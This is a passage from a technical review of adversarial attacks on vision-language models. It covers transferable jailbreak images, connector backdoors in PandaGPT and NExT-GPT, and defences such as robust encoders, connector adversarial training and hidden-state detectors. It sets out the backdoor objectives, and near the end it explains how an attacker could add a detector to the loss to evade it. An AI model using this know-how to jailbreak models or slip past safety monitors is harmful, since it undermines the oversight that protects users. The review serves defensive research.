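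Gupta and colleagues report that the images transferred poorly between Chameleon models, which have no connector, so a connector isn't necessary for transfer to fail. They suggest that the Chameleon models also represent images differently from one another, but they did not measure this. If they are right, the explanation applies to learned image representations in general, and the connector is only one place where these can differ. The comparison is limited because it involves a few related models, and because converting images into vocabulary entries creates an obstacle that projections don't have.

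### Universal images that did transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report more success. They optimised one image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on five other open models. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that Schaeffer and colleagues also used, the average success rate rose from 6.0 per cent without an attack to 52.2 per cent with the image. On two other collections, it rose from 40.6 to 71.1 per cent and from 35.1 to 58.5 per cent.

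Images from an older gradient attack in the same comparison transferred badly, as such images usually do. On SafeBench, one of the other collections, the attack succeeded in 97.8 per cent of cases on the model it was optimised against, but in an average of 20.0 per cent on other models, which is half the rate without an attack.

Cui and colleagues changed the text prompt as well as the image, which makes the image's own contribution smaller than the headline figures suggest. They also tested the changed prompt without an image, and with an image whose pixels the optimiser could choose freely. The final version restricted the image to smoother, more robust patterns. The table gives success rates in per cent:

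| Model | SafeBench: prompt only | Free image | Restricted image | AdvBench: prompt only | Free image | Restricted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (attacked) | 15.9 | 89.8 | 81.6 | 10.2 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 51.1 | 49.2 | 72.7 | 10.4 | 27.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.4 | 27.3 | 60.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 92.1 | 83.8 | 88.3 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.1V | 7.6 | 47.6 | 66.0 | 2.1 | 9.4 | 30.0 |

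LLaVA-1.6 complied with about nine in ten requests with the prompt alone, so the image added almost nothing. On the other three models that Cui and colleagues did not attack directly, the restricted image had a large effect, much larger than that of the free image. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion that optimisers need tighter constraints to find images that transfer.

GLM-4.1V complied with 46.0 per cent of the SafeBench requests without an attack, but only 7.6 per cent with the changed prompt and no image. Adding the free image brought the rate back to 47.6 per cent. The comparison didn't include an ordinary photograph or a blank image, so any picture might have had the same effect.

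On three small commercial models, the average rose from 20.0 to 32.3 per cent. Claude 3 Haiku went from 6 to 16 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 28 to 42 and GPT-4.1 nano from 26 to 38.8. Judging by the percentages, each model probably received about 50 requests. That is too few to establish an increase for any single model, but chance is unlikely to explain the increase across all three.

The restricted images also contained shapes resembling letters, whereas the free images had no recognisable structure. Cui and colleagues argue that many models learn to read text and recognise patterns, so they could all interpret such shapes similarly. If so, the image transferred partly because of what it depicts. Asking each model to describe or transcribe the image would test this.

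### Transferring what a picture shows

Most attacks on commercial models try to make the model describe the image as if it were a different picture, rather than obey a hidden instruction. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to alter the image so that its representations in freely available encoders such as CLIP match those of a target picture and a target text.

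*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares four earlier targeted methods on open models that the attacker did not use. These are their success rates in per cent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GLM-4.1V-9B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Chain of Attack | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
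| M-Attack | 3.5 | 13.8 | 13.4 | 25.7 |
| FOA-Attack | 3.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 28.3 |

M-Attack and FOA-Attack do better by matching details of the target picture as well as its overall representation, according to the overview in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). Both work best on LLaVA-1.5, which contains a CLIP encoder, and worst on Qwen2.5-VL, whose developers trained its encoder themselves. A related encoder would explain this pattern without involving connectors, although the models differ in many other ways. Chain of Attack succeeded on LLaVA in 49.5 per cent of cases in tests by Cao and colleagues, where the attacker had the victim's exact encoder. The drop to 2.1 per cent on LLaVA-1.5 also suggests that the encoder matters a great deal, although the criteria differ.

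Content may transfer more easily than unstructured patterns because different models have to learn it. Any useful encoder must separate tractors from bicycles, and any useful connector must pass the distinction on. If several encoders represent an image as a tractor, there is a fair chance that another model will too. Models don't share a similar training task that connects an unstructured pattern with a particular answer to every request. An attack using such a pattern depends on how one connector and one language model happen to respond to unusual inputs, and other models may respond differently.

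Universality alone is unlikely to prevent transfer. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a single perturbation that makes any photograph resemble a chosen target to unknown commercial models. "Universal" here means that one perturbation works for many photographs, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues need one image that works for many requests. Lu and colleagues note that finding a universal perturbation is harder than altering each photograph separately, partly because the perturbation can't rely on details of a particular image.

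The distinction between content and forced answers has exceptions. Neither text targets nor picture targets had a noticeable effect on LLaVA when Zhao and colleagues computed the images on other encoders. The studies also differ in ways other than their targets. Gupta and colleagues list three differences between their own attack and those that transferred: some put meaningful content into the picture, some provoked toxic language without making the model follow instructions, and some aimed at one specific result per image. They don't know which difference matters most. Refusals could also hide successful transfer, as may have happened with some text targets.

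Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with a harmless experiment. They would alter the same bicycle photograph twice, using the same models and budget, once to match a picture of a tractor and once to force the answer "a tractor in a field". They would then ask other models to describe both images. If only the first image transferred, refusals and differences in scoring could not explain the gap. Repeating the test on pairs of models that differ only in their connectors would show how much the connector contributes.

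## A connector tampered with before release: PandaGPT and NExT-GPT

The attacks described so far change the model's input but not the model. An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the model, a trained-in behaviour that stays inactive until the input contains a trigger. Wang and colleagues put one in the connector and left the encoder and the language model untouched. Their attack deliberately compromises the connector, whereas with altered images it is often unclear how much an attack's success depends on the connector.

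### Connectors as separate downloads

Developers share connectors separately because anyone can already download the two large networks. LLaVA's *Model Zoo* currently lists ten pretrained projectors, each for one pairing of encoder and language model. The *llava-v1.5-llama-3-8b-pretrain Model Card* offers another, which a third party trained for Llama 3. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, typically needs one file for the language model and another for image encoding and projection. In 2026 a user converted and shared a file of the second kind, *MiniMax M3 mmproj GGUF*, and reported that it passed smoke tests, which are quick checks that something works at all.

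A developer who follows PandaGPT's instructions requests the LLaMA weights from Meta, combines them with a file of changes from Vicuna's makers, and adds ImageBind and PandaGPT's own trained weights. In *PandaGPT*, Su, Lan and colleagues (2023) trained a linear projection, which is the connector, and some LoRA weights inside Vicuna. Anyone who downloads PandaGPT's weights is therefore trusting these researchers with part of the language model as well as the connector.

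Wang and colleagues assume that the developer gets the encoder and the language model from official sources and only the connector from the attacker. The developer can check that the assembled model loads and describes photographs sensibly, but a backdoored connector passes both checks if none of the test photographs contains the trigger.

### A region tied to a fixed sentence

The attacker starts with one sample, for example a photograph, and makes 49 variants of it with ordinary edits such as cropping and blurring. The attacker then adjusts the connector so that these 50 inputs make the language model answer "This is a backdoor", while other inputs still get normal captions. The connector's outputs for the 50 inputs lie close together, so a small region of the space now leads to the fixed sentence. The centre of that region serves as the target embedding for later inputs. The aim is

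L(C′(E(x + δ)), q) = y*, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where E is the encoder, C′ the tampered connector, L the language model, y* the fixed sentence and q a prompt that the attacker chose during the tampering.

PandaGPT passes ImageBind's vectors for images, sounds and texts through the same connector, so an image can trigger a backdoor planted with a sound. The backdoor can therefore be used even if the finished service accepts images but not sounds. Ordinary inputs had an average cosine similarity to the target of 0.19 to 0.54, depending on the combination. After optimisation, the average was at least 0.95.

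The attack combines two weaknesses, one in ImageBind and one in the connector. Zhang and colleagues had already moved images to chosen points in ImageBind's space without tampering with any model. With a clean connector, an image that matches the seed photograph's vector would only make the model describe what the photograph shows. The tampered connector makes the model output the attacker's sentence instead.

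### Success rates

Wang and colleagues tested PandaGPT, NExT-GPT and ChatBridge. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), NExT-GPT also joins ImageBind to Vicuna, but with transformer-based projection layers. Since PandaGPT and NExT-GPT share an encoder and a base language model, they are not fully independent tests. ChatBridge has a query-based connector, related to the Q-Former. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the full sentence. The budgets for sound and text were both 0.1, each on its own scale.

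| Model | Input used for tampering | Image, 8/255 | Image, 16/255 | Image, 32/255 | Sound | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | image | 92.5 | 96.5 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| PandaGPT | sound | 1.5 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| PandaGPT | text | 14.5 | 66.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| NExT-GPT | image | 83.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| NExT-GPT | sound | 10.0 | 59.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
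| NExT-GPT | text | 33.0 | 87.0 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| ChatBridge | image | 73.0 | 97.0 | 100 | 61.0 | – |
| ChatBridge | sound | 7.0 | 41.0 | 89.0 | 100 | – |

With the largest budgets, the attack succeeded up to 99.9 per cent of the time on PandaGPT and NExT-GPT when the later input was the same kind as the one used for tampering. When the kinds differed, the success rate was above 95 per cent in nine of twelve combinations. ChatBridge's rates across different kinds were lower, at 61 and 89 per cent, even with 12,000 optimisation steps instead of 500. Wang and colleagues suggest that its separate queries for each kind of input make alignment harder. They report 3,000 samples per setting, but ChatBridge's percentages are all whole numbers, which would be more typical of 100 samples.

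Only the image columns describe inputs an attacker could upload directly. For sound, Wang and colleagues altered features computed from the recording. For text, they altered ImageBind's vector without finding a sentence that would produce it, and they call this a diagnostic. At the common image budget of 8/255, images triggered backdoors planted with sound or text in only 1.5 to 33 per cent of cases. The high rates for images against these backdoors therefore depend on a budget up to four times as large.

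It is also unclear how much the tampering helps an attacker. For comparison, Wang and colleagues left PandaGPT's connector clean and optimised each input directly for the fixed sentence. This worked for 81.5 per cent of images, 98.5 per cent of sounds and 99.2 per cent of texts, so tampering with an image added 18 points for images and less than one for sounds and texts. They say the direct attack needs repeated access to the deployed model, but when the connector is public, as in their own scenario, an attacker can compute the inputs on a local copy. Tampering probably reduces the computation needed for each input, because the optimisation no longer has to run through the language model.

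The matched prompt limits the threat further. Wang and colleagues report no tests with other prompts, so someone who receives the altered picture and asks their own question may never see the sentence. The attack suits a service where the attacker submits both the picture and the prompt, but it does harm there only if somebody else relies on the answer. In content moderation, for example, the operator writes the prompt, so the attacker would have to know it before releasing the connector.

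All three are research models, and Su and colleagues describe PandaGPT as a prototype that isn't ready for real-world use. Wang and colleagues also exclude cross-attention connectors, because these are built into the language model and aren't shared as separate files.

### Signs of tampering

The tampered PandaGPT connectors never produced the sentence on unaltered inputs, but Wang and colleagues checked this only with inputs of the kind used for tampering. They report in their introduction that ordinary performance fell by at most 1.4 per cent, while their table of caption scores shows no loss. However, the table rounds changes to two decimals, which can hide losses in the smallest scores. The image connector's BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions, is 0.0700, so a loss of almost 7 per cent would still appear as 0.00.

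The weights of the tampered and clean connectors had a cosine similarity of 0.998 after tampering with an image and above 0.97 after tampering with sound or text. These values sound closer to 1 than they are. For two sets of weights of equal overall length and cosine similarity c, the relative difference is

√(2(1 − c))

which gives 0.063 for 0.998 and 0.245 for 0.97. Wang and colleagues measured 0.064 for the image connector, 0.238 for sound and 0.214 for text. The sound connector thus differs from the clean one by nearly a quarter of its overall size. Honest fine-tuning might change a connector just as much, but they give no figure for comparison.

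### Earlier backdoors

*TrojVLM* (2024) had already confined a backdoor to the connector of a vision-language model. Images with a trigger made the model insert a chosen text into an otherwise fitting answer. When Wang and colleagues tried this method on PandaGPT, it succeeded in 39.0 per cent of cases, compared with 99.5 per cent for their own. The comparison favours their method because it optimises each image individually, whereas *TrojVLM* uses a preset trigger. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, trains the projection and the language model together, so its results can't be attributed to the connector.

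*ProjLens* (2026) planted four backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B by fine-tuning the projector alone on partly poisoned data. The triggers were visible patterns, such as noise over the whole picture or an inserted icon, and they worked in 82.0 to 98.3 per cent of cases. Refusal backdoors triggered by a small patch or local noise worked in only 1.5 and 7.7 per cent of cases, respectively.

The backdoors also affected how the model processed clean images. In the version that made the model refuse to answer, the measured probability of the refusal rose from 13.3 to 50.9 per cent on images without the trigger, although the model almost never refused them. The tampered projector shifted the visual tokens of all images in nearly the same direction, and the size of the shift depended on the length of the encoder's patch vectors. An auditor who checks the probabilities might therefore notice a backdoor that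 does not show in the answers, but would have to know which answer to look for.

### Repairing a tampered connector

Wang and colleagues used an image to tamper with PandaGPT's connector, then tried to repair it by either fine-tuning it on clean captioned images or pruning it, which means removing inactive or suspicious parts. Before the repair, the SPICE score, which rates captions on objects, attributes and relations, was 0.185.

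| Repair | SPICE | Image success | Sound success | Text success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 5 passes through the data | 0.188 | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Fine-tuning, 20 passes | 0.188 | 81.0% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Pruning 20% | 0.173 | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Pruning 30% | 0.171 | 96.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Pruning 40% | 0.165 | 4.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

They conclude that repair improves security but worsens ordinary performance. This holds for pruning, where the only setting that worked lowered the caption score by 11 per cent. Fine-tuning did not lower the score after the first pass, but it hardly removed the backdoor. This is probably because ordinary photographs fall outside the tampered region, so the loss on their captions barely depends on what the connector does there.

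LLaVA's pretrained projectors are meant for further training on instructions, which normally adjusts the language model too. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor survives this training, but they acknowledge that adapting the language model may weaken the attack.

They also cleaned the altered images before the model received them. JPEG compression and all but the weakest blur stopped the attack completely. Reducing the number of colour levels worked only at the strongest setting. These steps lowered the caption score by 0.003 to 0.014. When the attacker included the same step in the optimisation, the success rate returned to at least 82.5 per cent for JPEG and 97 per cent for the other two.

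*ProjLens* offers a more precise repair for developers who have both a clean and a tampered version of the connector. The difference between their weight matrices is a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

W_tampered − W_clean = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The developer subtracts the largest few parts from the tampered matrix. For the refusal backdoor, subtracting one part from the second layer raised accuracy from 6.0 to 65.6 per cent. For a backdoor that appended a sentence to captions, the method raised the caption score only from 0.37 to 0.42 at best.

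A developer who downloaded a tampered connector but also has the clean one can use the clean one. The method is more useful to someone who fine-tuned a clean connector on outside data and later suspects the data.

### Fingerprints, signatures and retraining

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Hugging Face, a site that hosts many open models, displays one for large files. The LLaVA team's own upload, liuhaotian's *llava-v1.5-13b / mm_projector.bin*, has the same fingerprint as zwt123home123's *llava-v1.5-13b-vcache-1280 / mm_projector.bin*, so the second user's file is an exact copy. Because a tampered connector also has a fingerprint, the check only helps a developer who knows the original's fingerprint and trusts the original.

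Hugging Face also scans files. It labels the projector in liuhaotian's *llava-v1.5-7b* "Safe" and lists three code imports next to the label. The file is in pickle, a Python format that can run code when somebody opens the file, and the imports show which code it calls. A backdoor like that of Wang and colleagues consists only of changed numbers, so a scan for dangerous code would presumably miss it.

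A digital signature shows who released a file, so it would expose someone who uploads an altered connector under the LLaVA team's name. In Wang and colleagues' scenario, however, the connector's provider is the attacker and could sign the tampered file with a valid key.

Checking the weights isn't enough either, because a backdoor can be placed in a model's code. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, built one that shifts an internal representation whenever a chosen word appears in the text. They propose auditing the code that comes with a model as well as its weights.

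The surest way to fix a suspect connector is to train a new one from random weights, so that nothing from the suspect file remains. Wang and colleagues tested only repairs that start from the tampered weights. They note that many users can't afford to retrain an encoder or a language model, but training a connector takes much less compute. Su and colleagues trained PandaGPT's projection and LoRA weights in about seven hours on eight A100 GPUs, or about 56 GPU-hours. The training data has to be clean, because the backdoors in *ProjLens* entered the projector through poisoned data. Retraining is also less practical for recent models such as Qwen3-VL, whose developers trained the connector on far more data.

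## Defences for the encoder, the connector and the language model

A newly trained connector contains no backdoor, but it still passes the vision encoder's output for an altered image to the language model. Developers can respond by changing the encoder, the connector or the language model. So far the evidence favours a better encoder against small pixel changes, and safety training of the language model against pictures that openly show a harmful request. There is much less evidence that training the connector under attack helps by itself.

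### Encoders that resist small changes

Adversarial training adds an attack to every training step. The procedure looks for the most damaging change within a budget, then adjusts the network's weights so that this change does less damage. In 2024, Schlarmann, Hein and two colleagues applied the idea to CLIP in *Robust CLIP*, with a method known as FARE. With E the original encoder and E′ the copy in training, the loss for an image x is

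max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖E′(x + δ) − E(x)‖²

The search for δ looks for the change to the bicycle photograph that moves its features as far as possible from those the original CLIP produces, and training adjusts the encoder to bring them back. Training needs no captions or labels. If it works, the encoder gives roughly the original features for both the altered and the unaltered photograph. LLaVA's existing connector can already use those features, so a developer can swap the encoder without retraining anything else.

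The inequality that allowed attackers to ignore the connector also limits what they can do. If no permitted change to the image moves a patch vector by more than r, no visual token in the original LLaVA can move by more than σ_max(W)·r, whatever the attacker's target. But adversarial training reduces how far the patch vectors move only for changes that a short search finds, so it doesn't guarantee any particular r. A training loss that covers only CLIP's whole-image vector would also leave the patch vectors less protected.

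Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust-LLaVA* that FARE's robustness is limited because its developers trained for only two passes through ImageNet to preserve CLIP's abilities. Malik's team instead used two larger encoders, ViT-H and ViT-G, which other researchers had trained adversarially, first on web-scale data with CLIP's text encoder and then on ImageNet. These encoders were not trained to reproduce CLIP's features, so a connector trained on CLIP would not map their features correctly. The team therefore trained a new MLP connector for each encoder, then tuned the connector and Vicuna together, as in ordinary LLaVA training. Whether a new encoder needs a new connector thus depends on how closely its features match those of the old one.

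On COCO, a strong untargeted attack lowered the caption score of LLaVA with plain CLIP from 126.5 to 3.6 with perturbations of 4/255, and to 2.4 with 8/255. With FARE, the score fell from 117.3 to 35.1 and 18.0, and with the larger ViT-G encoder, from 110.4 to 76.6 and 47.1. ViT-G scored lowest of the three on unaltered photographs but more than twice as high as FARE under attack.

Malik, Naseer and Khan, three of the same researchers, extended the comparison in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with several encoders and attacked each complete model using its own gradients. The table gives average scores on two caption collections and four question-answering tests. All the robust encoders had a training budget of 4/255. The "strong" attack tries several correct answers as labels, then attacks the remaining difficult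 images again at higher numerical precision.

| Encoder | Captions: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, strong | Questions: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 26.1 | 19.1 | 10.1 |
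| ViT-G from *Robust-LLaVA* | 85.7 | 73.6 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 35.2 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 32.5 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L was adversarially trained on web-scale image and text data, without the later ImageNet stage. It is the same size as LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder, so size doesn't explain its lead over FARE. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, scored slightly higher than plain CLIP on unaltered COCO photographs (122.7 against 121.3) and much higher under attack at 8/255 (87.8 against 6.3).

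Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's lower ceiling to the requirement that it stay close to CLIP. That may be right, but AdvXLCLIP-L also had far more adversarial training data. Training an encoder at web scale with FARE's loss would distinguish between the two explanations. An outdated connector is unlikely to have caused FARE's lower scores, because Malik and colleagues say they used standard LLaVA training throughout the comparison, so FARE presumably had a newly trained connector too.

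At a perturbation budget of 8/255, a stronger attack lowers FARE's average captioning score from 39.0 to 13.0, so much of its apparent protection reflected the weakness of the earlier attack. The same change of attack lowers AdvXLCLIP-L's score by about a third.

### Costs and limits of robust encoders

Average scores on clean images don't show all the weaknesses of robust encoders. On TextVQA, where the model must read text in images, accuracy fell from 42.9 per cent with CLIP to 39.0 with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0 with FARE and 22.6 with ViT-G. Between the mildest and severest levels of simulated fog, the COCO score fell by 14 per cent with CLIP, 61 per cent with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84 per cent with FARE. Reduced contrast lowered the score by about 95 per cent with both robust encoders, compared with 31 per cent with CLIP, though both tolerated JPEG compression better than CLIP did. A developer who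 uses a robust encoder for a traffic camera might prevent a rare attack but get worse answers whenever there is fog.

A weak encoder also limits a model that has several encoders. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues gave one language model two encoders, each with its own projection. With ViT-G alone, the COCO score under a simpler attack at 4/255 was 93.2. Adding plain CLIP reduced the score to 18.1, close to the 12.4 of CLIP alone. Adding FARE instead reduced it to 64.8. The language model could have used the undisturbed visual tokens from ViT-G, but ordinary training had not taught it to give less weight to the other encoder's tokens.

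They also tried to make the model output one of three fixed sentences for each of 25 photographs. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and succeeded in all 75 cases with CLIP, even at 2/255. It never succeeded with ViT-G at budgets up to 8/255. With FARE, it failed every time at 4/255 and succeeded in 12 per cent of cases at 8/255. Malik, Naseer and Khan, however, describe such attacks on FARE at 8/255 as largely successful. Zero successes in 75 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 4 per cent.

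Neither study used a picture target or a text target, so we can only infer how well robust encoders resist images optimised to match a chosen embedding. Malik and colleagues did measure how far attacks move the connector's output. The average cosine similarity between clean and altered images' visual features after the MLP was 0.53 (an angle of 58 degrees) for CLIP and about 0.95 (18 degrees) for the AdvXLCLIP-L model with additional adversarial training. If the visual tokens of a bicycle and a tractor were 60 degrees apart, an 18-degree change would leave the bicycle's token at least 42 degrees from the tractor's, while a 58-degree change could bring it within 2 degrees. The smaller change is encouraging, but the figures are averages from attacks meant to spoil answers, and an attack with a picture target might move the tokens further.

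Robust encoders do little against pictures whose visible content is the attack, because an encoder that accurately represents what a picture shows will also accurately represent a request written in it. In HADES, a test that combines written words with generated harmful images, the attack success rate against LLaVA fell from 62.4 per cent with CLIP to 55.9 per cent with FARE and 48.1 per cent with ViT-G.

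### Training the connector under attack

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, leave the encoder alone and train the projection instead. Their method, ProEAT, first looks for a change of at most 8/255 that moves the connector's output as far as possible. It then adjusts the connector to reduce

‖C(E(x + δ)) − C(E(x))‖²

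A connector that gives the same output for every image would reduce this loss to zero, but the language model would then get no information from the image. The full method therefore adds a second loss on ordinary conversations to preserve the image content, and it trains the language model along with the connector.

Training can make the connector ignore directions that ordinary images don't need, but the connector can't restore a distinction that the encoder's output no longer contains. Suppose each patch vector has three coordinates: one for bicycles, one for tractors, and one that ordinary pictures never use. The bicycle is (1, 0, 0). If an attack moves it to (1, 0, 5), a connector that ignores the third coordinate restores the original without losing any information about ordinary pictures. If an attack that targets a picture of a tractor moves it to (0, 1, 0), the connector could hide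 the change only by treating bicycles and tractors alike.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training the projector helps more than making the encoder robust. They compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with Robust CLIP and with the trained projector on two kinds of jailbreak: FigStep's pictures of written requests, and pictures related to a harmful question. The first two columns give the attack's success rate.

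| Model | FigStep | Related pictures | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 36% | 32% | 55% |
| With Robust CLIP | 34% | 25% | 50% |
| With the trained projector | 4% | 16% | 53% |

The comparison doesn't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion for optimised images, because neither test uses any. FARE resists small pixel changes, and FigStep's pictures of large black letters contain none. It is unclear why a steadier connector should stop FigStep. The model may no longer read the writing well, which a TextVQA score would show. When Lu and colleagues raised the perturbation budget in training to 16/255, FigStep's success rate fell to zero, and they compare the effect to image purification. They think the meaning of the picture survives, but they don't test this with a reading task.

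Their ablation on Bunny, a smaller four-billion-parameter model, comes closer to isolating the connector's effect. All the defended versions had one pass of training, and the average covers three text jailbreaks as well as the two kinds of picture.

| Bunny | FigStep | Related pictures | Average of five attacks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42% | 15% | 27% | 55.4% |
| Without projector optimisation | 32% | 5% | 9% | 53.3% |
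| With projector optimisation | 23% | 2% | 7% | 54.7% |

Most of the improvement occurs without the connector's contribution, which is 9 points on FigStep and 2 points on the average. Another table lists 17 per cent on FigStep for what appears to be the same configuration after one pass, so differences between runs may be nearly as large as the connector's effect. None of the five attacks optimises an image against the defended model.

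The 2026 LLaVA study is a second, indirect test. Malik, Naseer and Khan started from AdvXLCLIP-L and kept it frozen. They used altered images either in LLaVA's second training stage alone or in both stages, the first of which trains only the connector. The table shows results for the strong attack at 8/255.

| Adversarial training | Captions: clean | Captions: attacked | Questions: clean | Questions: attacked |
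|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Second stage | 88.8 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| Both stages | 87.3 | 42.0 | 48.8 | 30.7 |

Training on altered images in the connector-only stage lowered the attacked caption score by 1.5 and raised accuracy on questions by half a point. Both changes are within the sampling error of tests with 500 images each. The connector also trains in the second stage, so it may still contribute there. A decisive test would train the connector on altered images and the language model only on clean ones.

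The two lower figures for clean captions are averages of the separate COCO and Flickr30k scores. Malik and colleagues list 92.1 and 89.3 instead, which don't match those scores. With the recalculated averages, adversarial training in the second stage lowered scores on clean captions by 7.3 points, not 4, and raised scores under attack by 1.9. The trade-off was better for questions, where the gain was 4.3 points.

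Adversarial training failed when it started from plain CLIP. Training on altered images in the second stage lowered the average caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and even the score under attack at 4/255 fell, from 9.6 to 3.3. The paper concludes that a robust encoder has to come first. The structure of the model suggests why. Plain CLIP may turn an altered bicycle into nearly the same patch vectors as an ordinary tractor. Training then requires the connector and the language model to output "bicycle" for one and "tractor" for the other from almost identical input. They can't do both, and training them to try makes them worse on ordinary pictures.

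Training the robust encoder as well during the second stage lowered the caption score under the strong attack from 43.5 to 35.1, perhaps because LLaVA's comparatively small training set undid some of what the encoder had learned from web-scale data.

### Safety training for the language model

A language model can learn to refuse a harmful request whether it arrives as text or as a picture. VLGuard, a set of safe and unsafe examples with pictures, provides the kind of training examples whose absence left LLaVA open to FigStep. This training wouldn't stop an attacker from making the model mistake a bicycle for a tractor. When Lu and colleagues tested LLaVA weights fine-tuned on VLGuard, the success rates of FigStep and the related pictures fell to zero, whereas reducing the modality gap had hardly changed the result on FigStep. Text jailbreaks built from templates still succeeded half the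 time against the fine-tuned model, and Lu and colleagues don't report its accuracy on ordinary questions.

ProEAT trains the language model to refuse 520 harmful questions, each paired with an altered ImageNet photograph and an optimised text suffix. On LLaVA, it reduced the average success rate of the five attacks from 45.2 to 5.4 per cent, compared with 11.2 for VLGuard and 43.8 for a robust encoder. FigStep's success rate was still 18 per cent. Training LLaVA with one fixed refusal sentence reduced that rate to zero, but the model also refused legitimate questions. This lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions to 50.5 per cent, compared with 57.7 with varied refusals.

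*SEA* (2025) avoids the expense of collecting unsafe pictures by using synthetic embeddings. For each example in a text dataset for safety training, it optimises a set of vectors in place of an image's visual tokens, so that the model responds as though it had received a suitable picture. It then trains the model to refuse with these vectors in its input.

*SEA* optimises vectors in the same direction as an attack on the connector's output, without needing pixels. It therefore takes little compute, but some of the vectors may lie outside the subspace that a connector like the original LLaVA's can reach. Safety training on such vectors might not carry over to real images. Testing the trained model on newly optimised images would show whether it does.

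Changing the prompt takes even less effort. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues either added a warning that the image might be adversarial or put an irrelevant sentence, about clouds over a forgotten city, before the request. With CLIP at 4/255, the warning raised the COCO score from 3.0 to 5.0, and the irrelevant sentence raised it to 5.3. With ViT-G, the warning raised it from 76.8 to 78.9, and the irrelevant sentence raised it to 87.7. Because the irrelevant sentence helped more, the warning's meaning probably didn't cause the improvement. The new wording may have disrupted an attack that depended on the exact prompt.

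### Detectors that read hidden states

A detector leaves the model as it is and looks for signs of an attack in the language model's hidden states. NEARSIDE, from 2024, uses a single direction. It subtracts the average hidden state for ordinary inputs from the average for inputs with adversarial images, and calls the difference a. For a new input with hidden state h, it computes

s = a · h

and reports an attack if s exceeds a threshold τ. *HiddenDetect* (2025) needs no altered images for this. It converts hidden states at several layers into scores over the vocabulary and measures how closely they resemble a pattern typical of refusal. The idea is that a model may register a request as unsafe internally even when it goes on to answer.

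An attacker who knows about such a detector and has the weights can include it in the optimisation. If J is the original attack loss, the new one is

J(x + δ) + λ · max(0, s(x + δ) − τ)

The second term is zero when the detector doesn't flag the image. A hidden state in Vicuna-7B has 4096 numbers, and NEARSIDE's test restricts only one combination of them, so the attacker has a lot of freedom. The attack might still fail if it has to change that combination to work. Only an experiment with the combined loss can settle this, because high accuracy on images computed without regard to the detector doesn't show how well it catches images optimised to evade it.

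Attacks are harder to detect when the target is another picture. If an altered photograph of a bicycle has exactly the same patch vectors as a photograph of a tractor, it also produces the same hidden states, so a detector that reads only those must pass both images or reject both. Real attacks match only approximately, which leaves some difference to detect, but the difference shrinks as the attack improves. *HiddenDetect* has the further problem that the model has no reason to refuse a picture of a tractor. Comparing the image's features from two different encoders could help, at least until the attacker optimises against both.

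### What a sound evaluation has to state

An evaluation first has to state which part of the model the attack went through, including which part's gradients the attacker used and whether the image contained a computed perturbation. If it doesn't mention the perturbation, a reader could take Lu and colleagues' FigStep result, which involved none, as evidence that connectors can resist optimised images.

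An evaluation of a defence must name the attack's target. Spoiling a caption, forcing a fixed sentence, matching a text and matching a picture are different tasks, and a defence may stop one but not another. For images optimised to match chosen embeddings, the most useful test would run one attack that matches a target picture at the encoder's output and another that does so at the connector's output, then ask the model to describe each attacked image. The defence has worked if the model still describes what the original image showed.

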